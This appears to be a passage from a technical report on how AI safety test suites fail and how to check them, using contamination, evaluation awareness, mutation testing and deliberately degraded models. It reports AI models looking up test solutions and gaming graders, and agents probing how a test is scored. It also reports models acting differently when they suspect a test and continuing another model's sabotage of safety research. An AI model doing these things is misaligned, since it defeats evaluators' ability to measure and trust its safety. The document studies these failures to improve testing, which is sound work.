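For tests of refusal, the shared pattern is probably the most important of these. If every harmful prompt in a suite has the same tone and vocabulary, a model can learn to refuse that style, even in newly written prompts. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that public safety datasets overuse obvious trigger words and contain many near-duplicates, which can make models look safer than they are. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing a set of meaning-preserving changes to each item before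 seeing any results, then reporting scores on both the original and changed versions.

Information that an agent finds during a test mostly affects tests of dangerous abilities. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found models looking up published solutions to security exercises. CAISI distinguishes this from *grader gaming*, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring program. Looking up a solution makes a model seem more capable than it is, so it tends to cause a false alarm. Grader gaming can do the same in an ability test, but in a test of good behaviour it could hide a regression. Isolating the test from the internet and reviewing the transcripts help against looked-up solutions, while grader gaming requires a better scoring program.

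Few developers and researchers give enough detail to show which of these problems they have ruled out. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents, including papers and developers' reports, and none addressed all five routes. The people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

### Whether to publish a suite

Publishing a suite lets outsiders check it. Researchers found the repeated trigger words in safety datasets because they could read the prompts. Publication also lets different developers run the same test, which makes their results easier to compare. However, leakage begins as soon as the prompts are online, and nobody can reverse it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, describes a similar trade-off, in which private test sets leak less but are harder for outsiders to audit.

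The case for secrecy is stronger for a release gate. The gate compares two versions from one developer, so other companies don't have to be able to run the test, but the prompts must not give the candidate an unfair advantage over the baseline. If the prompts are secret, the public has to take the developer's word for their quality unless the developer gives outside auditors confidential access, publishes a random sample as MLCommons does, or releases a set in full after retiring it.

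### Choosing among candidates

A suite can also mislead when nobody has seen its prompts. Suppose a gate passes any model that gives at most one unsafe response to 100 prompts. A model with a true unsafe rate of 2% passes with probability

$$0.98^{100} + 100 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{99} \approx 0.40$$

Now suppose that a developer has ten candidates, all with a true rate of 2%, and will release one that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

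$$1-(1-0.40)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

The gate would stop a single bad candidate 60% of the time, but it would almost never stop all ten. The one that passes is no safer than the other nine, and its measured rate of unsafe responses will be much lower than its true rate. About three times in four, at least one of the ten gives no unsafe responses during the test, so a developer who picks the best result would report a rate of zero.

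This can happen without bad faith, because developers routinely train several variants of a model and keep the one with the best results. Passing a flaky test if any of three runs passes has the same weakness, except that those runs all use the same model.

A larger test helps. If the gate allows at most ten unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts, each candidate passes about 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten candidates passes falls to about 10%. The developer can also tighten the standard to allow for the number of attempts. If a gate wrongly passes an unacceptable candidate 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong pass in ten independent attempts is 40%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% requires lowering the chance for each attempt to about 0.5%, which requires roughly 70% more responses per candidate for the same power. The number of attempts has to include abandoned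 candidates, which developers may be tempted to forget.

The candidates so far have passed by luck, but a developer can also adapt a candidate to the suite. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) compares this to repeatedly using a validation set, the data engineers use to choose between versions of a model. As people keep trying to improve a score, they select techniques that suit that particular test. If a developer sees that a candidate fails prompt 37 and adjusts the training until it passes, information about prompt 37 has entered the model even though the prompt was never in the training data.

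*The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a way to limit such adaptation. The developer works freely with an open practice set, while a program controls access to a hidden set. For each check, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the practice result, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden prompts. If they differ by more than a threshold that includes random noise, it returns the hidden result, also with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the developer has to replace the hidden set.

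In one demonstration, Dwork and colleagues used random labels, which no classifier can predict more than half the time. Ordinary reuse of the hidden set made a classifier look more than 60% accurate, while their method showed it was no better than chance. With their method, researchers can use the hidden set to answer a very large number of questions, provided few of them expose a large difference.

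The method is less suitable for rare failures. With a threshold of one percentage point, if a candidate's failure rate is 1% on the practice set by luck and 1.9% on the hidden set, the method would usually report 1%. It is simpler to keep a separate final set, run it only on the candidate the developer has already chosen, and return only the pass-or-fail decision. Each release then reveals very little about the prompts, but trying again on the same set after a failure brings back the problem of repeated submission.

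### Replacing the prompts

A developer can limit leakage and overuse by replacing some of the prompts after each release. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes tests that update automatically with information newer than a model's training data. This works well for questions about facts, but it protects safety prompts less because a new harmful request may still closely resemble thousands of old ones. Recent conversations with users are another source of new prompts.

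Rotation makes it harder to compare results over time. Suppose the baseline had an unsafe rate of 0.8% on last year's prompts and the candidate has a rate of 1.2% on this year's. The candidate may be worse, or the new prompts may be harder. The developer can find out by running the baseline on the new prompts too, which means keeping old models and the software they need working. To follow a trend over several years, the developer also needs some prompts that never change. These will gradually leak or become overused. If results keep improving on them but stay flat on new prompts, the old set has probably stopped being informative. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends combining a stable core of prompts with hidden prompts that change regularly and periodic checks by people.

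The replacements also have to be good tests. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose criteria for a safety benchmark that its owners can easily renew. It should be *effective*, with prompts that elicit unsafe responses from a wide range of models. It should have high *separability*, which they measure as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. And it should be *diverse*, covering many kinds of harm and finding failures in many of them.

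These aims can conflict, since a prompt that makes every model fail can't show which one is safer. For a regression suite, separability matters most, and the developer should measure it on closely related versions, which are harder to tell apart than models from different companies. Effectiveness matters less than it does for a public benchmark. A new fault would stand out on a prompt that the baseline always handles safely, even though that prompt scores poorly on effectiveness.

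### Models that recognise a test

Hidden and fresh prompts don't help if the model can tell that it is in a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They built a *probe*, a simple formula that turns this activity into a score. It was based on the average difference in activity between prompts whose answers said that the model was in a test and prompts whose answers didn't. Given one prompt of each kind from a separate set, the probe ranked them correctly 82% of the time. A classifier that used only prompt length did so 58% of the time.

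The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in each set, respectively, as test-like. The model evidently represents these prompts as artificial, but the experiment did not examine whether this changed its behaviour.

*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of its other runs. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. But a blatantly dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so the suspicion may not be the cause. Suspicion can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In one run, the model suspected a simulated test, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

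If suspicion does cause the difference, it can hide a regression. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $u_s$ its unsafe rate in those runs and $u_n$ its unsafe rate in the others. The suite measures

$$a\,u_s + (1-a)\,u_n$$

A baseline model with DeepSeek's unsafe rates, 24% when it suspects a test and 39% when it doesn't, would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.5% if it suspected a test in 10% of runs. Suppose a candidate suspects a test in half of its runs, and its unsafe rate is still 24% when it does but has risen to 45% when it doesn't. Its measured rate would be 34.5%, so it would look safer than the baseline. Users would find it less safe, because they would mostly use it when it doesn't suspect a test.

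Training can plausibly cause such a shift. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models, on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert misbehaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo, as an outside tester, found so much explicit awareness of being tested in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

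Agents may also try to find out what a test rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test tried to learn how the test was scored, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

AISI has tried to make its tests harder to recognise and to measure whether it succeeded. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. They started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the software that the tested model tries to use. Without further guidance, the simulating model often invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so they copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into their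 *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds the model during the test.

To check the simulation's realism, the researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, summarised the tasks and ran them again in the simulation. A model then saw a real transcript and a simulated one and had to pick the simulated one. Most models scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the new scaffolding with the original Petri on the sabotage scenarios, it judged the new version less test-like 74% of the time.

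The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable. Models asked to compare them with real work often pointed out how sensitive and high-stakes they were. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the *environment*, such as a fake-looking tool, from awareness that comes from the *task*. Better software can largely remove clues from the environment, but clues from the task are much harder to remove because a model rarely gets an opportunity to sabotage safety research in ordinary use. If such tasks did arise in real use, they might make the model equally suspicious, in which case the test would be fair.

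The researchers also counted how often models brought up the possibility of a test without being asked:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the researchers couldn't see its full reasoning. Models that did mention the possibility often carried on as if the situation were real, so mentioning a test doesn't mean that a model acted on its suspicion. In Petri, the model running the test can rewind a conversation when the tested model becomes suspicious and try a different approach, so counting only the final version of each conversation understates how often suspicion arose.

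None of the four models in the case study sabotaged the research. An April 2026 update, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, reports the same result for four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. All four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

The update included a second test, in which a model took over a task that another model had already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In the full paper of the same title, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that Opus 4.7 unusually often raised the possibility that it was being tested. A gate with Opus 4.6 as its baseline would record the drop from 3% to zero as an improvement, but Opus 4.7 may only have been better at recognising the test.

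A release gate should therefore measure evaluation awareness in both the baseline and the candidate, and treat a large increase as a reason to investigate even if the unsafe rate has fallen. It should use more than one measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six in open models and finds that their results barely correlate. The paper recommends varying the format of the prompts and rewriting them to resemble ordinary use.

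Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can bias the comparison between the candidate and the baseline. The discarded runs may be mostly those with the most blatant dangers, and a candidate that is more suspicious than the baseline would lose more of them. Runs in which a model recognises the test without mentioning it would also remain, and a deliberately degraded model could produce such runs too.

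## What planted faults have shown about tests of software and neural networks

Even an uncontaminated test suite may have no test that exercises an important fault. Software engineers have used mutation testing to look for such gaps since the 1970s.

### Mutation testing on a three-line program

The teaching notes *Lecture 2* illustrate the method with a function, `min`, that returns the smaller of two numbers:

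```
if (a < b)
    return a;
return b;
```

A test *kills* a mutant (a copy with a planted fault) if its result differs from the result on the original. Here are four mutants of `min` and what they return:

| Version | min(1, 2) | min(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Mutant A: `<` becomes `>` | 2 | 2 |
| Mutant B: always returns b | 2 | 1 |
| Mutant C: always returns a | 1 | 2 |
| Mutant D: `<` becomes `<=` | 1 | 1 |

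Suppose the suite's only test checks that min(1, 2) is 1. This test kills A and B. C survives because the suite has no case in which the second number is smaller, and adding a test of min(2, 1) kills it.

No test can kill D. It takes a different path only when the two numbers are equal, and then a and b are the same answer. D is an *equivalent mutant*, and engineers leave such mutants out of the *mutation score*:

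$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The suite catches two of the three planted faults (67%) with one test and all three with two. The fault that the first test missed, C, is more useful to the developer than the percentage because it shows which test to add.

A perfect score here means only that the suite detects three particular faults. Two assumptions connect it to the mistakes programmers make. One is that real faults are small. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues assume that a competent programmer's program is "close" to a correct one even when it is wrong. The other is that tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) describe this *coupling effect* in *Hints on Test Data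 Selection*.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Andrews (2005) compared automatically generated mutants to known faults in several programs and concluded that the mutants were similar to real faults. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A tester who invents a few clever faults may therefore judge a test suite less accurately than one who applies simple rules mechanically.

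Just, Jalali and colleagues ran a much larger experiment for *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs with 321,000 lines of code in total. For each fault, they had the program before and after the repair, and at least one test that failed on the first version and passed on the second. They generated 230,000 mutants of the repaired programs and checked whether the tests that exposed the real faults also exposed mutants. This coupling effect held for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the method could not cover the remaining 17%.

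The sample probably makes mutation testing look more effective than it is. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate repairs and kept only the faults that a test could reproduce and that they could separate from other code changes. The sample could not include faults that no developer had noticed.

They also found that suites that killed more mutants detected more real faults. Critics object that this correlation may come from suite size, since a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more real faults even if neither count predicts the other. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) controlled for size in C and Java programs and found that the correlation became weak. The paper also reports that two earlier studies of the same C program, with the same 38 faults, had reached opposite conclusions.

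This is partly because fewer than 1% of their mutants behaved like the real faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 mutants do. A suite that kills 900 of the others but none of those 10 scores 90%, while a suite that kills all 10 and 790 others scores only 80%, even though it is better at detecting faults like the real ones.

Yet Papadakis and colleagues also found that the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. So killing more mutants improves a suite, but a score of 80% doesn't mean the suite would catch 80% of real faults, and a difference of a few points between two suites means little.

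Mutants are therefore more useful for guiding the writing of tests than for grading them, and industry has used them this way. One of the earlier studies that Papadakis and colleagues list used mutants to improve the tests of a safety-critical industrial system. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Harman and colleagues at Meta, in which mutants guide a language model that writes new tests.

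The evidence for the coupling effect comes from conventional code. In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) points out that researchers have yet to establish it for self-driving cars, where accidents often come from interactions between components. Shin also proposes calling a mutant *weakly* killed if the fault changes the car's steering or speed, and *strongly* killed if the car breaks a safety rule that the original obeyed. The distinction matters for any safety suite because a test may detect a change in behaviour without detecting that the change is dangerous.

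### Equivalent mutants and the denominator

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, because the problem is undecidable in general, so somebody has to decide which surviving mutants to exclude from the score. That decision can change the score a lot. Suppose a suite kills 8 of 20 mutants, for a score of 40%. If the developer presumes that the other 12 are equivalent and excludes them, the score rises to 100%, though the suite has not changed. Any of the 12 that are not equivalent are faults that the suite misses and that are no longer counted in the score.

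For *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) built 60 tasks that measure how well language models design digital circuits, and required the tests for each task to kill at least 95% of its mutants. All 60 tasks seemed to qualify, but for 12 of them Bhadra had excluded a total of 72 mutants that looked equivalent on inspection. When Bhadra later ran the tests on those mutants, the tests killed 36, so at least half had been wrongly excluded. The other 36 survived, which doesn't prove that they are equivalent. With all 72 counted, only 49 tasks qualified. The number fell to 46 when Bhadra also stopped counting kills that came from a separate mathematical check instead of the tests.

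Bhadra had also revised the tests for ten of the tasks to reach 95%, and seven of those ten now fail the standard. Part of the apparent improvement had come from excluding mutants. A mutation score can be gamed as easily as any other target, most easily by arguing that surviving mutants should be excluded.

### When two trainings of the same network differ

In ordinary software, one different output is enough to kill a mutant. That rule does not work for neural networks, because training involves random starting values and a random order of examples. Two networks trained with the same code and data will produce different outputs on some inputs, so a difference between an original and a mutant may be unrelated to the planted fault.

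Jahangirova and Tonella proposed comparing groups of networks instead, and a tool called DeepCrime put their idea into practice. DeepCrime trains the original network 20 times and the mutant 20 times, then measures the accuracy of all 40 networks on the test set. The test set kills the mutant if the difference in accuracy has a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two average accuracies divided by their typical spread:

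$$d = \frac{|\bar a_{\text{original}} - \bar a_{\text{mutant}}|}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy among networks of the same kind.

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, examined how repeatable DeepCrime's verdicts were. They trained 200 copies of a network that reads handwritten digits, and 200 copies of each of five mutants, which were trained with between 3% and 31% of the data removed. Then they repeatedly drew 20 copies of the original and 20 of a mutant at random and applied DeepCrime's rule. They also applied it to two groups of unmodified networks.

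| Training data removed | How often the rule declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

If two researchers each trained their own networks and removed 9.29% of the data, they would disagree about half the time on whether the same test set kills the same mutant. Chance also produced an inconsistency in DeepCrime's published networks, where the rule counts the mutant that lost 9.29% of its data as killed but not the one that lost 12.38%.

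The first row of the table is an *unchanged control*, a second group of unmodified networks that goes through the whole procedure as if it were a mutant. Any kill in that row is false. The rate of 6% is close to the 5% expected from a threshold of 0.05, and the effect-size condition does not lower it. With 20 networks in each group, an ordinary t-test is significant only when the observed $d$ is at least about 0.64, so every significant result exceeds 0.5. For the digit network, that corresponds to about four more errors in 10,000 images. With 100 networks in each group, a $d$ of 0.28 would be significant, so the condition would exclude some significant results, and false kills would fall to about one in 2,000.

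A few false kills can make a useless test set appear to detect faults. If a developer plants 20 faults that the tests can't detect, a false-kill rate of 6% gives a 71% chance of at least one kill. The control shows how many kills to expect from chance alone.

Bhadra's program once reported that the tests for a circuit had killed 11 of 11 mutants. The test files were missing, so every run ended in an error, and the program counted each error as a kill. It would have counted the original circuit as killed too. The program now runs the unmodified circuit first and stops if that run fails.

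### A probability instead of a verdict

Tambon and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how likely the rule is to kill a mutant, instead of reporting one yes or no. They draw fresh groups of 20 from the trained networks 100 times and count the kills, $k$. If all kill probabilities are equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives this distribution for the probability $\pi$:

$$\pi \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 101-k)$$

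With 45 kills in 100 comparisons, the estimate is 45% and the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%. That interval is too narrow because all 100 comparisons reuse the same 200 originals and 200 mutants. The researchers therefore also resample the networks 100 times, repeat the calculation for each resample and average the results. For the mutant that lost 18.57% of its data, this gives an estimate of 80% with an interval 40 percentage points wide, so considerable uncertainty remains even with 200 trainings of each version.

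They then compare the averaged distribution with two ideal distributions, one for a mutant that the tests always kill and one for a mutant that they never kill. A ratio above 1 means that the mutant is closer to the always-killed ideal. Unmodified digit networks had a ratio of 0.76. The mutant without 9.29% of its data had a ratio of 1.00, which supports neither verdict, and the mutant without 30.93% had a ratio above 2. The ratio is harder to interpret than the probability it comes from. For example, a mutant that the tests kill four times out of five gets a ratio of only 1.05, which is weak evidence on the researchers' scale.

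Randomness can also enter when a finished network runs. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plants faults in robot vision models by switching off random parts of the network during use. It runs the original and the mutant repeatedly on every image, and declares a kill if, on at least one image, the outputs differ significantly more often than chance would explain. If the original model's outputs already vary, this rule needs a correction for the number of images, because an unchanged model could otherwise easily be declared killed. A comparison of two finished language models would have the same problem, since their noise comes mostly from sampling responses.

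### How strong a fault to plant

A fault that wrecks the network tells the developer little, because any test set would detect it, and a fault that is too weak may be equivalent to no fault at all. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MUFF*, search for the strength in between. Their tool, MuFF, alters a finished network instead of training a new one. In one version it picks 5% of the network's weights (the numbers that training sets) and shrinks each one:

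$$w' = w\,(1-\lambda)$$

The search starts with an intermediate $\lambda$. If the training data kills the mutant, the tool tries a weaker fault, and if the mutant survives, it tries a stronger one. After several rounds, it gets close to the weakest fault the data can detect. Generating a mutant took under six minutes on average, compared with almost six hours for DeepCrime.

MuFF also checks that a mutant's results are stable. It starts with 20 trained networks and adds mutated copies, up to 100, until the standard error of their average accuracy is below 5% of the average. This removes highly unstable mutants, which were common in an older tool. But for a network with 99% accuracy, the check allows a standard error of almost five percentage points, while a difference of 0.04 points can trigger the kill rule. Whether a mutant is killed can therefore still change from one repeat to the next,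 especially near the weakest detectable fault, where the search ends. Since MuFF keeps only mutants that the data killed, some of them were probably killed by chance.

Kim and colleagues made a poor test set by removing the inputs on which the network was least confident, to see whether mutants could distinguish it from a good one. On the digit network, the removal lowered the mutation score by an average of 85% for DeepCrime's mutants and 100% for MuFF's. Most of the detection therefore depended on the low-confidence inputs, which is further evidence against quarantining a safety suite's unstable prompts.

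Both tools exclude from the score any mutant that the training data can't kill, assuming it is probably equivalent. If the training data detects noise when it affects at least 30% of the examples, and the test set detects it only from 50%, the test set covers 50 of the 70 detectable percentage points and scores 71%. Excluding these mutants avoids Bhadra's manual judgements, but it also leaves out any fault that appears only on inputs unlike the training data. Such faults may be the worst kind for safety.

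A fault that is hard to detect isn't necessarily realistic. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, measured the two properties separately and found little connection between them. Their measure of realism compares which test inputs expose the mutant with which inputs expose a real fault in the same system:

$$\text{realism} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m_t, f_t)}{\sum_t \max(m_t, f_t)}$$

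Here $m_t$ and $f_t$ are the probabilities that input $t$ exposes the mutant and the real fault. Suppose three inputs expose the mutant with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the real fault with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The realism is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. Median realism was between about 0.15 and 0.30 for most kinds of mutation, so the typical mutant overlapped only slightly with the real fault, though a few came close to 1. These figures may be too high, because two trainings of an unmodified network also disagree on difficult inputs, and a mutant and a real fault that both fail there by chance will look alike.

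Ahmed and Makedonski then kept only the kinds of mutation that had often produced mutants both harder to kill and more realistic than the median. On a separate collection of 24 real faults, this cut the number of mutants to run by more than half, from 4,939 to 2,194. The share above the median on both counts rose only from 22.1% to 26.6%, so selection hardly made the typical mutant more realistic.

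### An audit of KernelBench

Mutation testing has recently exposed gaps in the tests that researchers use to score AI models. KernelBench is a benchmark in which language models write *kernels*, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Researchers use its verdicts to rank models publicly and to reward them in training, so a model can learn to exploit whatever the official check misses. Du and colleagues planted 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 of its problems.

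Removing the mutants that didn't compile, duplicated one another or were identical to the original left 8,253. The study counted only the 7,384 for which it found a *witness*, a valid input on which the mutant gives a wrong result. The official check, which uses five random inputs, detected 6,136 of these and missed the other 16.9%. Requiring a witness avoids presuming that detectable mutants are equivalent to the original in behavior, but it also leaves out real faults for which nobody found an input. The mutation score is 83.1% if all 869 mutants without a witness are equivalent, and 74.3% if none of them is.

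| Kind of fault | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a plus for a minus | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as wrong handling of ties | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as skipping the last items | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation between parallel steps | 27.8% |
| Numerical precision | 78.6% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of planted faults. Arithmetic faults make up almost half of the total because code contains many plus and minus signs to change. If all six kinds counted equally, the check would miss about 28% of faults. The results by kind are more informative than either average.

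Precision faults escape because the check has to allow for legitimate variation. Because of rounding, two correct kernels can give slightly different answers, so the check accepts an output $y$ if it is close enough to the reference $r$:

$$|y-r| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|r|$$

One problem requires a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. With 393,216 numbers, the average share is about 0.0000025, and the test's tolerance is four thousand times larger, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every time. For the same reason, a safety gate with a fixed margin can miss a large relative increase in the rate of a rare failure.

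Tests miss other faults because of the inputs they use. Many official inputs lie between 0 and 1, where deleting a step that replaces negative numbers with zero changes nothing. More random draws from the same range would never expose the deletion.

Harsher inputs can expose more faults, but they can also make correct kernels fail. When Du and colleagues rebuilt a published method that uses a very wide range of inputs, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They therefore tried every new input on a correct kernel first, which is the same idea as the unchanged control. They also found that a stricter version of the benchmark detected 8.5 percentage points more of the faults than the official check, with 4.0 points coming from four new kinds of input and 4.5 from a tighter tolerance.

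Choosing inputs deliberately worked much better. For each problem, Du and colleagues selected the two inputs that together killed the most mutants. These pairs detected 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. Part of that gain came from fitting the inputs to the particular mutants. When the researchers chose inputs using half of the mutants and scored them on the other half, the inputs detected 94.8%.

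They also asked a language model to write inputs that would expose 1,154 faults the official check had missed. With only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs exposed 42.9% of them. Showing it examples of the altered code raised this to 57.3%, and describing the general kinds of fault and the safe range of inputs raised it to 61.0%. The model had more attempts per problem when given the descriptions, so they may not be better than the examples. But describing the kinds of fault clearly helped, and the model did not have to see the planted faults.

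It is less certain how often a real faulty kernel would pass. As a check, Du and colleagues had a language model write 60 optimised kernels without telling it about the planted faults. Of the three that were wrong, one didn't compile, and the other two had errors that resembled kinds of fault the researchers had planted. That is encouraging, but two errors are far too few to show that real faults occur in the same proportions as the planted ones.

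### Hardware designs

Bhadra applied the same method to RTLLM, a widely used benchmark in which language models write descriptions of digital circuits. Of its 50 designs, 46 could be audited, and the original version of each passed its own tests. The tests for 33 of these killed fewer than 95% of the mutants, and the median was 74%. Among the largest third of designs, measured by number of mutants, the median was only 61.4%, so the low scores aren't simply due to designs with very few mutants.

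For three designs, the tests killed no mutants. One of these designs had only one mutant, which is normally very weak evidence, but that mutant inverted the output of an adder, and a test that accepts it can't be checking the sum properly. Another had ten mutants, all with the same kind of fault, so its score is little evidence of how well the tests catch other kinds.

The audit found one fault that nobody had planted. The official solution for a division circuit failed its own tests, giving a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123. A benchmark with such an error can reject a correct design.

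Bhadra could not audit a third benchmark, Nvidia's CVDP, because planting a fault requires a correct design to start from. Nvidia keeps the benchmark's reference solutions secret so that they don't leak into training data.

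## Deliberately degraded models as a check on safety suites

Bhadra could plant faults only in a circuit design known to be correct. No language model is correct in that sense, but a regression test compares a candidate with a baseline, which the developer already has. The developer can degrade a copy of that baseline and run it through the suite as if it were a candidate.

Planting the fault matters because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which examines whether one training method makes misbehaviour worse, uses planted faults because the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown and it is hard to control for everything else that differs between two models.

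### Measuring how sensitive a suite is

Suppose that one candidate in ten has a safety regression and that the gate blocks 5% of sound candidates. If the gate catches 60% of the regressions, a candidate that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If it catches 99%, that chance is 0.1%. Developers can use degraded models to estimate what share of regressions the gate catches, at least for the faults they plant. They can't learn this from results on real candidates, because a missed regression looks like a correct release.

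The full procedure uses several kinds of fault, each at several strengths. The developer runs the suite on each degraded version and records how often the gate blocks it. Plotting this rate against the fault's strength gives a *sensitivity curve*.

A fault that appears in 1% of responses to a tenth of the suite's prompts affects one response in a thousand overall. If the baseline never answers these prompts unsafely, a single unsafe response is enough to catch the fault. The probability of seeing at least one is $1-0.999^{100}$, about 10%, in a run of 100 responses, and $1-0.999^{3000}$, about 95%, in a run of 3,000.

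The same fault is far harder to catch if the baseline already has an unsafe rate of 0.8%. The fault raises the overall rate to about 0.9%, and detecting that rise with 90% power takes about 144,000 responses from each version. But on the affected tenth of the prompts, the rate rises from 0.8% to 1.8%, and about 2,200 responses from each version are enough. A developer who doesn't know where the fault is can test ten categories separately. With a stricter significance threshold to allow for ten tests, that takes about 3,800 responses per category, or 38,000 from each version.

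A developer could plot a curve for a whole gate by replacing a small share of the baseline's responses with responses from a badly degraded model and treating the mixture as a candidate. For example, the baseline might be unsafe in 0.8% of its responses to the suite and the degraded model in 20%. The gate might block a candidate only when the whole 95% interval for its increase in unsafe rate over the baseline lies above zero.

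| Share from the degraded model | Unsafe rate of the mixture | Blocked, with 1,000 responses per version | Blocked, with 10,000 responses per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.90% | 4% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.99% | 7% | 30% |
| 2% | 1.18% | 14% | 78% |
| 3% | 1.38% | 24% | 98% |
| 5% | 1.76% | 48% | Over 99% |

The top row is the unchanged control. Below it, the larger test has a much steeper curve, so a developer whose gate misses a 1% mixture can fix this by collecting more responses. If no prompt triggered the fault, both columns would stay at 2.5% in every row. A curve can therefore distinguish two of the reasons a degraded model might wrongly pass, because more responses raise the curve if the model passed by chance but leave it flat if the prompts don't trigger the fault.

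Mixing is an illustration, not a method from a published experiment. It would take little compute, since a developer could draw thousands of mixtures from stored responses. But a mixture imitates only a fault that appears occasionally, at full strength. A model that is slightly more compliant on every prompt might produce a different curve. For an agent, the developer would have to mix whole sessions rather than single responses.

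Estimating a single mutation score for the suite precisely takes many degraded models. If the suite detects 14 of 20, the score is 70%, but the Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. With 70 detected out of 100, it still runs from 60% to 78%. These intervals also assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults that could occur, but in practice someone chose them. Twenty models built from four faults at five strengths each also provide much less information than 20 models with unrelated faults. A curve of detection rate against fault strength for each kind of fault is therefore more useful than the total score.

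### Ways to degrade a model

Researchers often call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. They usually make one by *narrow fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, and the effects can spread well beyond those examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Any measurement of a fault's strength therefore has to be reported with the set of prompts used.

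Some planted faults come from data that look harmless. One of the models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* is trained on conversations in which the user is always right and the model agrees. The fault appears if the model also agrees with users who are wrong. Such a model imitates an accidental regression well because none of its training data shows the fault.

Developers already use *compression*, such as storing a model's weights with fewer digits, to save money. A heavily compressed copy is therefore a realistic candidate, but the developer doesn't know in advance how compression has damaged it and has to measure that separately.

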